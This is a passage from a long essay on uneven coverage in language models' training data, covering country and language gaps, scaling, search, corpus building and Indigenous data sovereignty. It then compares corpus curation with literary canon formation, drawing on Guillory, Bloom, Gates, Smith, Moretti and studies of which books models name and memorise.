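Some of the correlation may come from the method, because a culture with more documents has more chances to meet the test for memorisation. People born in eight of the countries mostly agreed with the classification when they judged which items were typical of their culture, which gives it some independent support. But Li and colleagues studied one small model and did not retrain it with different documents. They counted documents in the finished training corpus, after its developers had filtered the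 web, so their results connect the gaps to the training text but do not show whether writers or developers made that text uneven.

### A language is not a country

Developers often describe a model's coverage by listing its languages, which can hide gaps between countries. French is one of the best-supported languages, yet the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it is the official language, had some of the lowest scores in TiEBe.

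In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in datasets used to train and test language programs. They examined 13,462 dataset records from papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. Only 18% clearly identified a country whose people or texts the dataset represented. Among those records, China accounted for 89% of the country labels for Chinese, as one might expect. Brazil and Portugal together accounted for about 69% of the labels for Portuguese. France, Switzerland and Canada accounted for about 63% of the labels for French, although French is an official language in more than twenty other countries.

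No dataset in this archive clearly represented 39 of the world's 197 countries. Nwatu and colleagues also paired each country with each of 30 tasks, such as translation or question answering, and found no dataset for 79.2% of the pairs. These figures describe research datasets, not the web text used in pretraining, and many datasets may represent a country without saying so. The figures matter here mainly because researchers cannot measure a gap without test data.

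For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, institutions abroad made most of the existing datasets about the country. Researchers based in Egypt contributed to 11% of the datasets representing Egypt, while those in China contributed to 75% of the datasets representing China. The people who choose a dataset's questions also decide what counts as knowing a country, which may be its presidents, its proverbs or its bus routes. Foreign researchers can still do careful work, and some may come from the country they study.

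### Larger models

Larger models recall more facts about almost every subject. In ListQA, Mistral's smallest model scored 3.3% and its largest 25.7%. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also reports that factual recall rises with both a model's size and a topic's frequency. But continents ranked in much the same order by score for large and small models, so greater size had not removed the gaps.

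Gu and colleagues' exponent of 1.15, which links a model's size to the rarest facts it can learn, suggests that a model would have to be 40^(1/1.15), or about 25, times as large to cover a neglected subject whose facts are 40 times rarer. This is only a rough estimate, because the exponent comes from small models. As models grew, the gap between the two subjects would widen before it closed, because a small model would learn neither subject, a medium-sized one would learn only A, the better-covered one, and a very large one would learn both.

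Calderon and colleagues found many facts from little-read Wikipedia pages stored in Gemini 3 Pro, so the largest models may already be near the last stage for subjects with Wikipedia pages. Training on newer text can also be mistaken for better memory. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o in TiEBe, but only two points higher on events before 2023.

### Search

A model that can look things up depends less on what its weights contain. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer to each question. Scores rose by 34 to 65 points, far more than with extra reasoning. Gemma 4 31B went from 16% to 80.5%, which suggests that its main problem was missing facts rather than difficulty writing a list.

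This is close to the best case for search, because the researchers wrote every question from an existing page and supplied that page. They did not report the gains by continent, so the experiment cannot show whether search narrows the gap between Africa and North America. A real search tool must find the page itself, and for some subjects there may be little to find. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 reputable websites for 433 of GPT-5 mini's subjects that Wikipedia did not cover and found no usable page for 28% of them. The model may have invented some of those subjects, but the search cannot distinguish them from real subjects with no good page online.

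Search therefore fixes gaps that arose after someone published a page, including those that a filter or a small model caused, but it cannot supply what nobody has put online. It also helps only if the user or the model searches for the missing subject, and a request for a town famous for lace would not prompt a model to search for Orlenz.

### Building corpora for neglected languages

Developers can also change the training data on purpose. BigScience, an international collaboration of volunteer researchers, made an early large attempt with BLOOM, released in 2022. It chose text in 46 human languages, including several African and Indian ones that commercial developers had mostly neglected. In Somide's 2026 audit, BLOOM's tokeniser still had the lowest premium for Yoruba. But Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini argue that projects covering many languages at once often end up with little text in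 each, and that the quality of this text is uneven.

A language model can cover many languages and still have very little training data in most of them. Apertus, which Swiss universities released in 2025, covers more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of its pretraining data is in languages other than English. Even if that 40% were split equally among 1,000 languages, each would have 0.04% of the data, and English would have 1,500 times as much.

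The alternative is to concentrate on one language. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini took a small model trained on English and continued its training on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese. It did better in Portuguese than a model given further English training, and better than a model of the same size that other researchers had trained in Portuguese from scratch. This is good evidence that deliberate curation improves a model's command of a language, but weaker evidence that it improves coverage of subjects, since a model can write excellent Portuguese and still answer questions about Mozambique badly. A fair test would ask the model TiEBe's questions, or similar ones, before and after the extra training and report the results for each Portuguese-speaking country.

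### Communities that do not want to be included

Researchers in this area often treat a gap as something to close, but some communities object to developers closing it without their consent. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty hold that a people should govern the collection and use of data about them, including their language. They point out that a company can collect recordings or stories without paying and then sell a product built on them back to the community. Some knowledge is meant only for certain people or occasions, and developers cannot enforce those limits once a model's weights contain the text. A community also cannot easily withdraw a text after many developers have copied it.

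Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, gathered hundreds of hours of recordings from Māori speakers and used them to train speech-recognition models for their language. It keeps control of the recordings and licenses them under the principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, so others may use them only in ways that benefit Māori. This work shows that a community can have useful language technology without releasing its data to everyone. Because the models transcribe speech, they do not show whether a chatbot would know more about Māori history.

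Refusal also has a drawback. If the descendants of the Orlenz lace workers kept their grandmothers' letters out of every corpus, a model could still learn about the girls from outsiders' accounts and might repeat those views with confidence. The descendants might reasonably accept that, or they might publish some letters on a site that search tools can read but training crawlers are not allowed to copy. A model would get the same low benchmark score whether developers had overlooked the letters or the descendants had withheld them, so researchers who want to know if a gap is an injustice need to ask the people it concerns.

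## The case that building a model resembles forming a literary canon

Long before language models existed, literary scholars argued about who was left out of the literary canon and whether that was unjust. They asked why schools taught some books and not others, and whether adding neglected authors to a reading list would help the people those authors wrote about. Like a model's developers, the people who maintain a canon reduce an enormous amount of writing to a small part that later readers keep encountering.

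In the United States, the argument over the canon was fiercest in the 1980s and early 1990s. Villa (2012), in *The Concept of Canon in Literary Studies*, dates a change of tone to 1984, when William Bennett, then head of the federal National Endowment for the Humanities, published a report defending the traditional canon. Supporters thought a shared set of great books preserved the nation's heritage, while opponents thought it perpetuated discrimination against minorities.

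### Greatness and the work of recovery

Harold Bloom gave the best-known defence of the canon in *The Western Canon* (1994). Villa quotes his claim that writers enter the canon only by "aesthetic strength", a mixture of originality, knowledge, mental power and command of language. Bloom found a quality he called strangeness in most of his 26 central authors. He thought readers never quite get used to Dante's strangeness, but have absorbed Shakespeare's so fully that they no longer notice it. In Bloom's account, writers do the selecting by struggling against powerful predecessors, and the critic records who survived. Villa objects that this account depends on the critic's ability to detect the struggle, which Bloom takes for granted.

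If Bloom is right that strangeness makes a work canonical, curating a corpus has little in common with forming a canon, because no quality filter selects for strangeness. A classifier that rewards resemblance to accepted examples may even penalise it. A copy of GPT-3's filter scored prize-winning plays and poetry below amateur fan fiction, so it was not measuring aesthetic strength.

U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *An Aesthetic and Political Order* summarises why Henry Louis Gates Jr. wanted to build a canon as well as criticise one. Hume, Kant, Jefferson and Hegel had all tied Black people's claim to natural rights to whether they had produced great literature, so Black anthologists of the early twentieth century collected poems and stories partly as a political defence against racism. Gates thought this work was worth continuing because a syllabus still reproduced both an aesthetic and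 a political order. He was also wary of overrating it, and in *The Master's Pieces* (1992) he mocked critics who finish a clever reading and feel as if they had righted a real injustice.

In extracts from his book *Loose Canons* that appear in NEH's *Henry Louis Gates, Jr*, Gates argues that the works of the Black canon belong together because they repeat and revise one another's themes and figures of speech, not only because their authors are Black. The same works also belong to American literature as a whole, since Black and white writers influenced each other.

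Many of the texts first had to be found. Gates and his colleagues gathered more than 40,000 texts for a project on Black periodicals, and in 1982 he rediscovered *Our Nig*, a novel that Harriet E. Wilson published in 1859. He later edited *The Norton Anthology of African American Literature* with Nellie McKay. Fox's *Shaping an African American Literary Canon* reviewed that anthology alongside a rival, and each ran to more than 2,000 pages. The nearest equivalent for a model is finding and digitising neglected writing. Loosening a filter would not have added *Our Nig* to a corpus before Gates rediscovered it.

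### Guillory on the list and the school

John Guillory thought that both sides had misunderstood what they were fighting over. *The Ideology of Canon-Formation* (Guillory, 1983) began with a smaller case, the early criticism of the poet T. S. Eliot, who preferred Donne and Dryden to Milton and rejected nearly all Romantic and Victorian poetry. The critic Cleanth Brooks later presented Eliot's preferences as a canon, and university English departments adopted much of it in their teaching. Eliot and Brooks had strong religious and political commitments, but their literary judgments were more persuasive because they seemed detached from those commitments. Guillory wanted to move beyond the circular claim that works should be canonical because they are good.

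Ten years later, in *Cultural Capital*, Guillory (1993) distinguished the canon from the syllabus. He called the canon "an imaginary totality of works" because nobody has read all of it and no complete list of it has ever gone unchallenged. A syllabus is a real list that a teacher draws up for a particular course.

Guillory's main example was Stanford University's course on Western culture, whose reading list became a national controversy. U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Allegories of Multiculturalism* (2013) quotes his argument that a syllabus begins with selection rather than elimination. A teacher who chooses twelve books has not shut out the others the way a society shuts out a minority. Guillory thought the course's real fault was to present its books as the expression of one continuous culture from ancient Greece to the present. The books might share no basic ideas, and students would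 misread them by looking for a unity they lacked.

Guillory then turned from the books to the students. He borrowed the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "cultural capital" for the knowledge, tastes and ways of speaking that bring a person social advantages. Schools distribute this capital unequally because they control who learns to read and write in the ways that society rewards. Suppose a university replaces half its set texts with books by working-class women but still admits very few working-class women. The list represents them much better, but most of them are no closer to a degree. Guillory thought it necessary to recover neglected authors, but he cared more about who had access to education than about which authors were taught.

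*Allegories of Multiculturalism* criticizes Guillory for neglecting education outside schools. The promoters of Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Great Books of the Western World* tried to teach the general public to read critically. One commenter on the article defended Guillory by pointing out that employers value a degree from an ordinary college more than years of private reading, however much the reader has learned.

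Guillory's distinction applies well to language models. "High-quality data" is an imagined whole, like the canon, and developers disagree about what belongs in it. A training corpus is a real list, like a syllabus, and anyone with access can search it. Toro Isaza and Kopp, who studied models' reading lists, worry that a small and unrepresentative group of AI professionals now makes these selections. If Guillory's argument applies here, a more varied corpus would be only part of the answer. Adding Odia novels to the training data, for example, would not lower the extra cost of running a chatbot in Odia, because that cost depends on the tokeniser.

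### Survival and the market

In *Contingencies of Value*, Barbara Herrnstein Smith (1988) argued that a classic lasts through a long series of interactions with changing circumstances and with the ways a culture selects and passes on its works. She compared this process to the evolution of species. She rejected the common explanations that powerful institutions had conspired to preserve the classic or that each generation had independently recognised the same timeless virtues in it.

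Works that survive also become more likely to keep surviving. People copy, quote and teach a new poem if they find it useful or enjoyable. The poem is then still available when later readers want something different from poetry, and it has already helped shape what they expect poems to be like. An equally good poem that went out of print has neither advantage. Smith thought that this process favours works that do not radically undermine established beliefs. The reading notes *Herrnstein Smith & Fish vs. Dasenbrock* offer Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound* as a possible counterexample. If Smith is right, a corpus rich in classics could skew a model's viewpoints as well as its subjects.

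Franco Moretti argued that readers and the market shape the canon more than schools do. In his essay "The Slaughterhouse of Literature" (2000), he estimated that even a generous canon of 200 nineteenth-century British novels would be about 0.5% of those published. Almost nobody reads the rest. In his account, buyers had usually chosen the canon before professors ratified it. Sherlock Holmes was popular at once but became a respectable academic subject only about a century later. Moretti compared the Holmes stories with those of forgotten rivals and argued that readers had rewarded Conan Doyle's handling of clues, and that his early popularity then attracted more readers.

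If schools do most of the selecting, as Guillory argues, a model should know the books that teachers assign and juries admire, but if the market does, as Moretti argues, it should know the books that sell.

### Comparing the two processes

Canon formation and model building both start from works that somebody has already judged good. An anthologist consults earlier anthologies, and GPT-3's filter favoured pages that resembled ones already classed as good. This is close to the circular reasoning that Guillory wanted to escape.

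Institutions then turn one group's preferences into a standard that other people adopt. In *Henry Louis Gates Jr. on What Makes a Classic African American Text*, Gates recalls that the Penguin Classics series was the canon for his generation, and that he regretted for years that it lacked Black authors. The publisher's choices mattered because so many readers and teachers relied on them. Eliot's preferences reached the universities through Brooks and became a curriculum. Reddit users' votes reached GPT-3's classifier through WebText.

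Much of the exclusion is unintended in both cases. A teacher with twelve weeks leaves out books because there isn't time for them, and no developer set out to remove quilters' websites. However, Guillory's point about selection fits only some of a developer's work. It fits the choice to add Wikipedia, but using a word list to delete pages, as Google did for C4, is elimination.

The closest resemblance is in repetition, where Smith's account of survival has a counterpart in the experiments on how frequency affects what a model retains. Models can add to the repetition when their output becomes training text. For example, if human writers mention two novels in the ratio 60 to 40 and tuning squares these odds, a model names the better-known novel 69% of the time. If model output then makes up 45% of the next corpus, about the synthetic share of the main K2 corpus, that novel's share of mentions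 rises from 60% to 64%. Repeating the cycle with the same human text raises the share to about 72%, where it levels off. Developers choose what their synthetic text is about, so the real effect on novels could be much smaller.

### The books that models name

The most direct test of the comparison is to ask models for books. Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025), in *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3. They varied the wording of their requests, asking for 5 to 100 books described as "fiction", "classic", "literary canon", "Western literary canon", "global literary canon" or simply "books". The models returned 30,302 title-author pairs, with 2,238 different titles.

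| Title | Times named |
|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 652 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 489 |
| *To Kill a Mockingbird* | 443 |
| *1984* | 418 |
| *Don Quixote* | 391 |
| *Jane Eyre* | 371 |
| *The Odyssey* | 357 |
| *Wuthering Heights* | 353 |
| *One Hundred Years of Solitude* | 336 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 322 |

All four models named *Pride and Prejudice* most often. The ten most frequent titles made up less than 0.5% of the distinct titles but almost 14% of the answers, while the median title came up only twice. Even when the prompt asked only for "books" or "fiction", half of the ten most frequent titles were firmly canonical.

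Asking for a "global" canon changed little. Only 15% of the authors in it came from outside the Western world. A looser count, of authors with at least one nationality from outside the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia, put the share at 20%, compared with 14% for "literary canon" and 12% for "Western literary canon". More than 60% of the authors still came from the United States and the United Kingdom. In the "global" top ten, only *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and *The Epic of Gilgamesh* came from outside Europe and the United States.

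How skewed this is depends on the comparison. Americans made up 52% of the distinct authors, which matches their share of the world's registered books, while the British made up 20% but account for only 3% of publishing. Women were 41% of the distinct authors, far more than on Bennett's and Bloom's lists. But the models named the average male author 1.6 times as often as the average female author, so women received only about 31% of the mentions.

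The models named few authors from some countries but mentioned each of them often. Colombians were 0.3% of the authors but averaged about 36 mentions each, compared with about 7 for Americans. A single famous novelist can represent a country in this way, as happens in many world literature courses.

Toro Isaza and Kopp prompted only in English and tested only American companies' models, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. *Generative AI and Canon Studies*, a scholar's essay on short fiction from Articulations, also found different models remarkably consistent. The models repeated several of the scholar's choices, such as Chekhov, Borges and Munro. They left out Hans Christian Andersen at first, but could explain why he belonged once the scholar mentioned him. In this case, the default list was narrower than what the models could discuss.

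### The books that models know by heart

A model can recommend a novel even if it was trained only on reviews of it, so *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested which books' text GPT-4 had memorised. The researchers took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names, and the model had to supply the name after it was hidden. One of the researchers tried the same task without looking anything up and got none right, and always guessing "Mary" would have scored 0.6%. A high score on a book therefore means the model had almost certainly memorised some of its text.

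| Type of book | Names GPT-4 supplied correctly |
|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Horror | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first Harry Potter book. It did much better on books that people copy and quote online than on Pulitzer nominees or bestsellers. It scored well on few books in either of those groups, so approval from schools and literary institutions doesn't explain the whole pattern, and neither do sales. Among older books, GPT-4's score correlated strongly with the number of web pages containing phrases from the text, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.84 depending on the search engine or corpus. For newer books, the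 correlations were between 0.21 and 0.41.

Chang and colleagues caution that web copies may not be the cause. Popular books are also in libraries, academic articles and book collections, any of which may have been in the training data. Copyright probably matters too, because anyone may post the full text of a novel that is out of copyright, such as *Emma*. Many of these novels are also standard school texts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being taught in schools from the effect of copyright.

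Well-known books also affected GPT-4's answers about other books. When it guessed a name wrongly, it was more likely to choose one from novels it had memorised than one from novels it had not. OLMo-7B made a similar mistake when it associated kimonos with South Koreans.

*GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested how well models recall poetry from two national canons. Iranians quote the medieval poets Hafez and Saadi in everyday conversation, often starting a couplet for someone else to finish. For couplets from 50 poems by each poet, the test gave models the poet's name and the first line and asked for the second. A similar test used 350 pairs of lines from Shakespeare's sonnets. Answers with small errors counted as correct. The last column shows how often models picked Hafez's real line from three choices, where guessing would score 33%.

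| Model | Completes Shakespeare | Completes Hafez | Completes Saadi | Recognises Hafez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6% | 44.5% | 2.6% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3% | 3.6% | not tested | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 50.9% |

The difference between Hafez and Saadi is more informative than the one between English and Persian. Both poets are central to the Iranian canon and wrote the same kind of poem in the same language, so weak Persian alone cannot explain GPT-5.2's difficulty with Saadi. Being canonical in Iran was not enough to make a poet's words available in the model. GPT-5.2's training text may have contained more copies of Hafez's poems, but the developers have not published that text.

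GPT-5.2 could still pick out Saadi's line 85.5% of the time, so it had retained more of his poetry than it could recite. Post-training may account for part of this gap. The pretrained Gemma 2 completed 20.6% of the Shakespeare lines and the instruction-tuned version 4.6%. For Qwen 2.5, the scores were 8.3% and 2.0%. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh treat this comparison as preliminary because they tested only two pairs of models and worded the prompts differently for each version.

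### What novels contribute

A model may learn habits of writing from a novel even if it never recalls the title. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) tested this with BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts hidden words rather than the next word. They trained one version on two billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels.

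Both versions then guessed hidden words in text they had not seen. Adding fiction to the training data raised accuracy on novels from 54% to 66% and lowered it slightly on Wikipedia, from 65% to 63%. Even on Wikipedia, the version trained with novels was better at guessing words such as "you", "she", "could", "know" and "want", though it was worse at some first names. Roland and So conclude that fiction taught the model to keep track of people through a passage and to present what they think, say and might do.

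The two versions also produced different kinds of text. In a sample of 50 generated sentences, those from the Wikipedia version resembled reference works or sports and music databases. About half of those from the other version included dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. Roland and So suggest that the voice of today's chatbots comes partly from this ability to imitate people. The experiment supports the narrower claim that novels changed BERT, a small model by current standards that had no post-training.

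BERT and OpenAI's first GPT both learned from BookCorpus, a set of about 7,000 novels, many of them romance or fantasy rather than the books critics had been arguing over. Researchers liked it partly because it contained whole books with the sentences in order. Its creators described the contents as free books by unpublished authors, but Chang and colleagues found *Fifty Shades of Grey* and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol* among them. BERT could fill in hidden names from *Fifty Shades* 13% of the time and scored close to zero on nearly everything else. These books came to influence language models because they were convenient to use, without any critic or school having proposed them.

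### Cataloguing the books

Later collections, such as Books3 in *The Pile*, were much larger. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found about 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA, roughly a third of them fiction. The books included work by Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith. Some developers have also drawn on shadow libraries, websites such as Library Genesis and Z-Library that distribute books without the copyright holders' permission.

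In *Canons in the Shadows*, Antoine Mazières and Thierry Poibeau (2025) describe a plan to find out what these libraries hold by combining tens of millions of records from Library Genesis, Z-Library and two public book sites. Because the records are often poor, the researchers check them against one another and separate each work from its many editions. They publish only information about the books, not the texts.

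*MajinBook* (Mazières and Poibeau, 2025) links files in shadow libraries to entries on Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books. Its first large dataset covers more than 539,000 English-language books from three centuries, with each book's genre, date of first publication and popularity. Researchers could use it to check whether a model is more accurate about a novel because more people have rated it, or whether it is more accurate about older books than about equally popular newer ones.

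A book with no Goodreads entry can't be matched, so the least-read books are the most likely to be missing from the catalogue, much as Moretti's forgotten novels are missing from literary histories. A shadow library's holdings also differ from a training set. A developer may have used only some of the files, filtered them or included its preferred ones more than once, and only the developer's records can show which of these it did.

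### Echoing a canon or forming one

A model that names *Pride and Prejudice* more than any other book may be repeating what teachers, publishers and readers have said for two centuries. Toro Isaza and Kopp suspect that English training text contains far more discussion of a small range of authors than of others, but they could not separate the effect of the training text from that of tuning. To show that a model helps form a canon, researchers would need evidence that it changes the ranking it inherited and that people read or teach differently as a result.

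Researchers could use the training data of an open model such as Olmo to test whether the ranking changes. They could count how often each novel appears in lists of recommended books in the corpus and compare this with how often the model recommends it. If *Pride and Prejudice* made up 1% of the recommendations in the corpus and 5% of the model's, the model would be concentrating recommendations that were more widely spread in the corpus. Repeating the comparison on versions saved after each stage of training would show at which stage the concentration arose. Based on Parikh's one-word census, supervised fine-tuning would be the first stage to check.

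The effect on readers is harder to measure. Toro Isaza and Kopp expect people to rely increasingly on AI assistants to discover books, but they did not study any readers. Comparing library loans and course lists from before and after ChatGPT's release might reveal a change, although films and prizes affect these too. Researchers could get more convincing evidence from an experiment by giving some readers a model's suggestions and others a librarian's, then recording what they borrowed over the following year.

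## Where the comparison with a literary canon fails

Critics and teachers choose books for people to read, whereas developers choose text to make a program better at predicting words, and hardly anyone looks at that text afterwards. Both processes repeat some works and neglect others, but they differ in what they select, who can see the selection and how long it lasts.

### Whole works and fragments

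A critic who puts *1984* in the canon recommends the whole novel, but training does not treat a novel as a unit. Each passage changes the weights a little, and a sentence that thousands of websites quote changes them far more than the chapter it came from. This suggests that a model might retain common phrases rather than whole works.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3. At every tenth character of a book, the researchers gave a model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. *The Great Gatsby* alone supplied about 27,000 of these tests. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. Even that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens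 (geometric mean).

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and it reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from its first few words. A model can therefore retain a complete work even though training never treats it as a unit. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a later legal discussion of these experiments, points out that the models were not chatbots. The result shows what the weights retain, but a finished product might not print the same text.

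Language models recall many works only in part. When Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into a training corpus, four copies of a passage were enough to improve a large model's predictions of it, but exact recall did not improve noticeably until there were 16 copies. People also know most classics by reputation and a few quotations, so partial knowledge alone does not distinguish a model from a well-read person.

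Canon formation and model training differ in how they handle stories that exist in many versions. *Multilingual in Name Only* (2026) measured how fully three models reproduced the plots of known works. All three reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare" completely and those of the Urdu classics hardly at all. The paper suggests that models memorise a fable if it circulates with one fixed plot, but not if it circulates in many variants. A critic can recognise a dozen tellings as one story and teach it as a classic, but in training, the differences between tellings may keep a model from memorising any one plot. The paper also concludes that the Urdu canon is absent from the training data, but a model's failure to reproduce a plot is weak evidence for that.

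### Do models treat all writing alike?

Robbins, in *The New Canon Wars*, objects more broadly that AI systems process all writing as an "undifferentiated sea of language patterns". Robbins helped set up a university course in great books after trying GPT-3 in 2020, and came to think that such systems could not understand influence. Teaching the *Odyssey* means explaining how the poem circulated, which translations lasted and which later works grew out of it. For Robbins, a book is great if it has such a genealogy, and *Dream of the Red Chamber* qualifies even though defenders of the Western canon long undervalued it.

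Models retain some texts much better than others, contrary to the claim about an undifferentiated sea. Llama 3.1 70B could recite *1984* but not most of the other books in the test, and GPT-4's recall of novels was also very uneven. This unevenness also affects how well models summarise arguments. *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (Farrell, 2025) recounts a test by the literary theorist Leif Weatherby, in which a model correctly summarised *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous work of critical theory, but made mistakes about a colleague's little-discussed book on a related subject. It wrongly attributed to the colleague the view that mathematics is socially constructed, which is common among other writers in the field. This is one anecdote about an older model, but it fits the finding that models fill gaps in their knowledge of rare subjects with material from common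 ones.

Robbins's argument about influence is stronger. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and nothing in that process records that Homer came before Virgil or that Virgil borrowed from him. A model that explains the borrowing correctly has probably learned the explanation from critics, though most students do too. Robbins accepts that a model can be told about influence but says it cannot "yet" map influence for itself.

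Robbins also argues that scholars must check such accounts against the original sources. A model can recite how Jan Ingen-Housz identified the role of the green parts of plants, whereas a teacher can take students through the original papers. This is a good reason to keep teaching people to check claims, but models could still be useful for studying influence. The scholar who wrote about short fiction in Articulations thought models could help find influential stories that translation records and readers' ratings had missed. A researcher could then check each suggestion.

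### A short list and a vast corpus

A canon is useful because it is short. Someone who reads a book a week will finish fewer than 3,000 in a lifetime, so reading each recommended book leaves less time for others. Developers face no such limit when they add text to a model's training data. In *The Library, the Cemetery, and the Birth of the Superreader*, Epstein (2026) imagines the resulting model as a reader with no lifespan that attentively reads every page of every book ever written.

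Training corpora are also selective. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 kept about 1% of the Common Crawl text by size, not much more than the share of novels in the canon by Moretti's generous estimate. But the remaining text was still about two million times as long as *The Great Gatsby*, so a forgotten novel is much more likely to be in a training corpus than on a syllabus.

However, including a work in the corpus does not guarantee that the model will retain it. The experiments on frequency suggest that works also share limited room in the weights, and that adding other text can weaken what a model retains about any one of them. Training therefore imposes a limit like the one that makes a teacher choose twelve books. The teacher knows which books are missing from the course, but a developer may never find out which of millions of documents left no lasting trace.

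### Public lists and secret corpora

Anyone can read an anthology's contents page and object to the selection, but the public cannot inspect the corpora behind most commercial models. Canon formation is also partly hidden, since publishers rarely explain why they rejected a manuscript, though critics can at least argue about the books that publishers accepted.

People have argued fiercely about corpora when they have learned what was in them. Books3 became notorious this way, and authors have sued developers over it. But these cases concern permission and payment. A judge may have to decide whether a company could lawfully copy a novel, but has no reason to ask whether the corpus should have contained more novels from Mozambique. The stakes can still be higher than in any dispute over a syllabus, since Cooper and colleagues note that a court could order a model destroyed if it counts as an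 infringing copy of a book.

Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) propose addressing part of the dispute outside court. Creators, users and intermediaries such as publishers and AI companies would negotiate criteria for each field for attributing a model's output to its sources. Researchers would then build a system based on those criteria and test whether it met each group's goals. The negotiations would give writers a say they now lack, but AI companies would have to reveal enough about their data for anyone to check the attributions.

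### Readers who never see the source

A student who distrusts a critic's account of *Pride and Prejudice* can read the novel, but someone who asks a chatbot about the Orlenz lace school sees only the answer. Unless the product cites its sources, they cannot tell whether the answer is based on a pupil's memoir, a tourist's letter or a guess. Looking inside the model helps little because, as Perlow explains in *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, the weights are too numerous and complex to interpret directly. Researchers sometimes remove some of the weights and see what stops working, which Perlow compares to learning about the brain from a railway worker whose skull had been pierced by an iron rod.

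Researchers with access to both the model and its corpus have better methods, such as influence functions, which estimate how much a given answer would change if a training document had carried more weight. In a slide, the statistician Cosma Shalizi shows an example from Grosse and colleagues' 2023 work on these functions and identifies the text as Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. These functions estimate a document's influence on a model's answer, whereas Robbins has in mind influence like Homer's on Virgil.

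Researchers can also interpret a corpus through the model trained on it. Roland and So compared how well their two versions of BERT predicted hidden words in novels that neither had seen. The version trained partly on fiction gave the hidden word about twice as much probability on average. For each of 50 authors, they then closely read the passage where this version had the largest advantage. All 50 passages had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or another tense moment, such as a reconciliation at a hospital bed in a romance. Roland and So concluded that BERT had learned from novels how people behave towards one another when something important is at stake.

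This is recognisably literary criticism, applied to a corpus instead of a novel. But Roland and So collected the novels and trained the models themselves, which nobody outside the companies can do for the most widely used chatbots.

### Generations and months

A canon usually takes generations to change, but a developer can replace a model within months. A developer can also change a model's answers in an afternoon by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a product adds to every conversation. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the questions explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political test.

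The training text changes more slowly. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model as a stack of layers that change at different speeds, with the corpus the slowest and the prompt among the fastest. In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Shalizi similarly observe that companies retrain their largest models only at long intervals because of the cost, but can update hidden prompts quickly. A new model may also learn from much the same web pages and books as the last one. Replacing a model is therefore more like printing a new edition of an anthology than starting a new canon, unless its developers also change the data.

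Prompts do not always overcome the earlier layers either. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite work in which a model's own position persisted while it played an assigned character. Some models are easier to steer than others. A prompt that asks for the case in favour of the lace school also cannot supply facts that the model never retained. A teacher, too, can depart from the canon for one course without changing what most people read. The difference in speed matters most for accountability, because critics had decades to argue over which novels to teach, whereas a company can change a chatbot's default behaviour before outsiders have finished measuring it.

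### Counting groups or gaining control

Guillory thought people who counted the groups represented on a reading list had misunderstood the issue, because a fairer list does not bring excluded students into the classroom. In his account, which U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, the fight over representation moved into universities after liberals lost ground in national politics. The sociologist Todd Gitlin more bluntly accused campaigners of "mistaking a 'culture' for a politics".

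The same objection applies to counting the groups in a corpus, because a perfectly balanced corpus would still leave a few companies in control of the models trained on it. Researchers can count documents in an open dataset without anyone's permission, but they cannot set the price of a commercial model or decide what it refuses to discuss. They may therefore focus mostly on the part of the problem that is easiest to measure.

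*AI as Social Technology* describes how merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into standard grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of grain elevators bought grain from farmers, then mixed lower grades with just enough good grain to sell the whole batch at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked merely technical. Developers' quality tiers for web pages resemble these grades, because the people who wrote the pages neither set the tiers nor share in the profits. More accurate grades might have helped the farmers a little, but the owners would still have controlled the elevators.

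Gates replied to this kind of argument that the relation between criticism and social struggle is "highly mediated" but real. A student who asks a chatbot for ten great novels and gets none by a Black author receives a faint version of the racist claim that the early Black anthologists set out to refute. Nobody has measured how much such answers affect readers.

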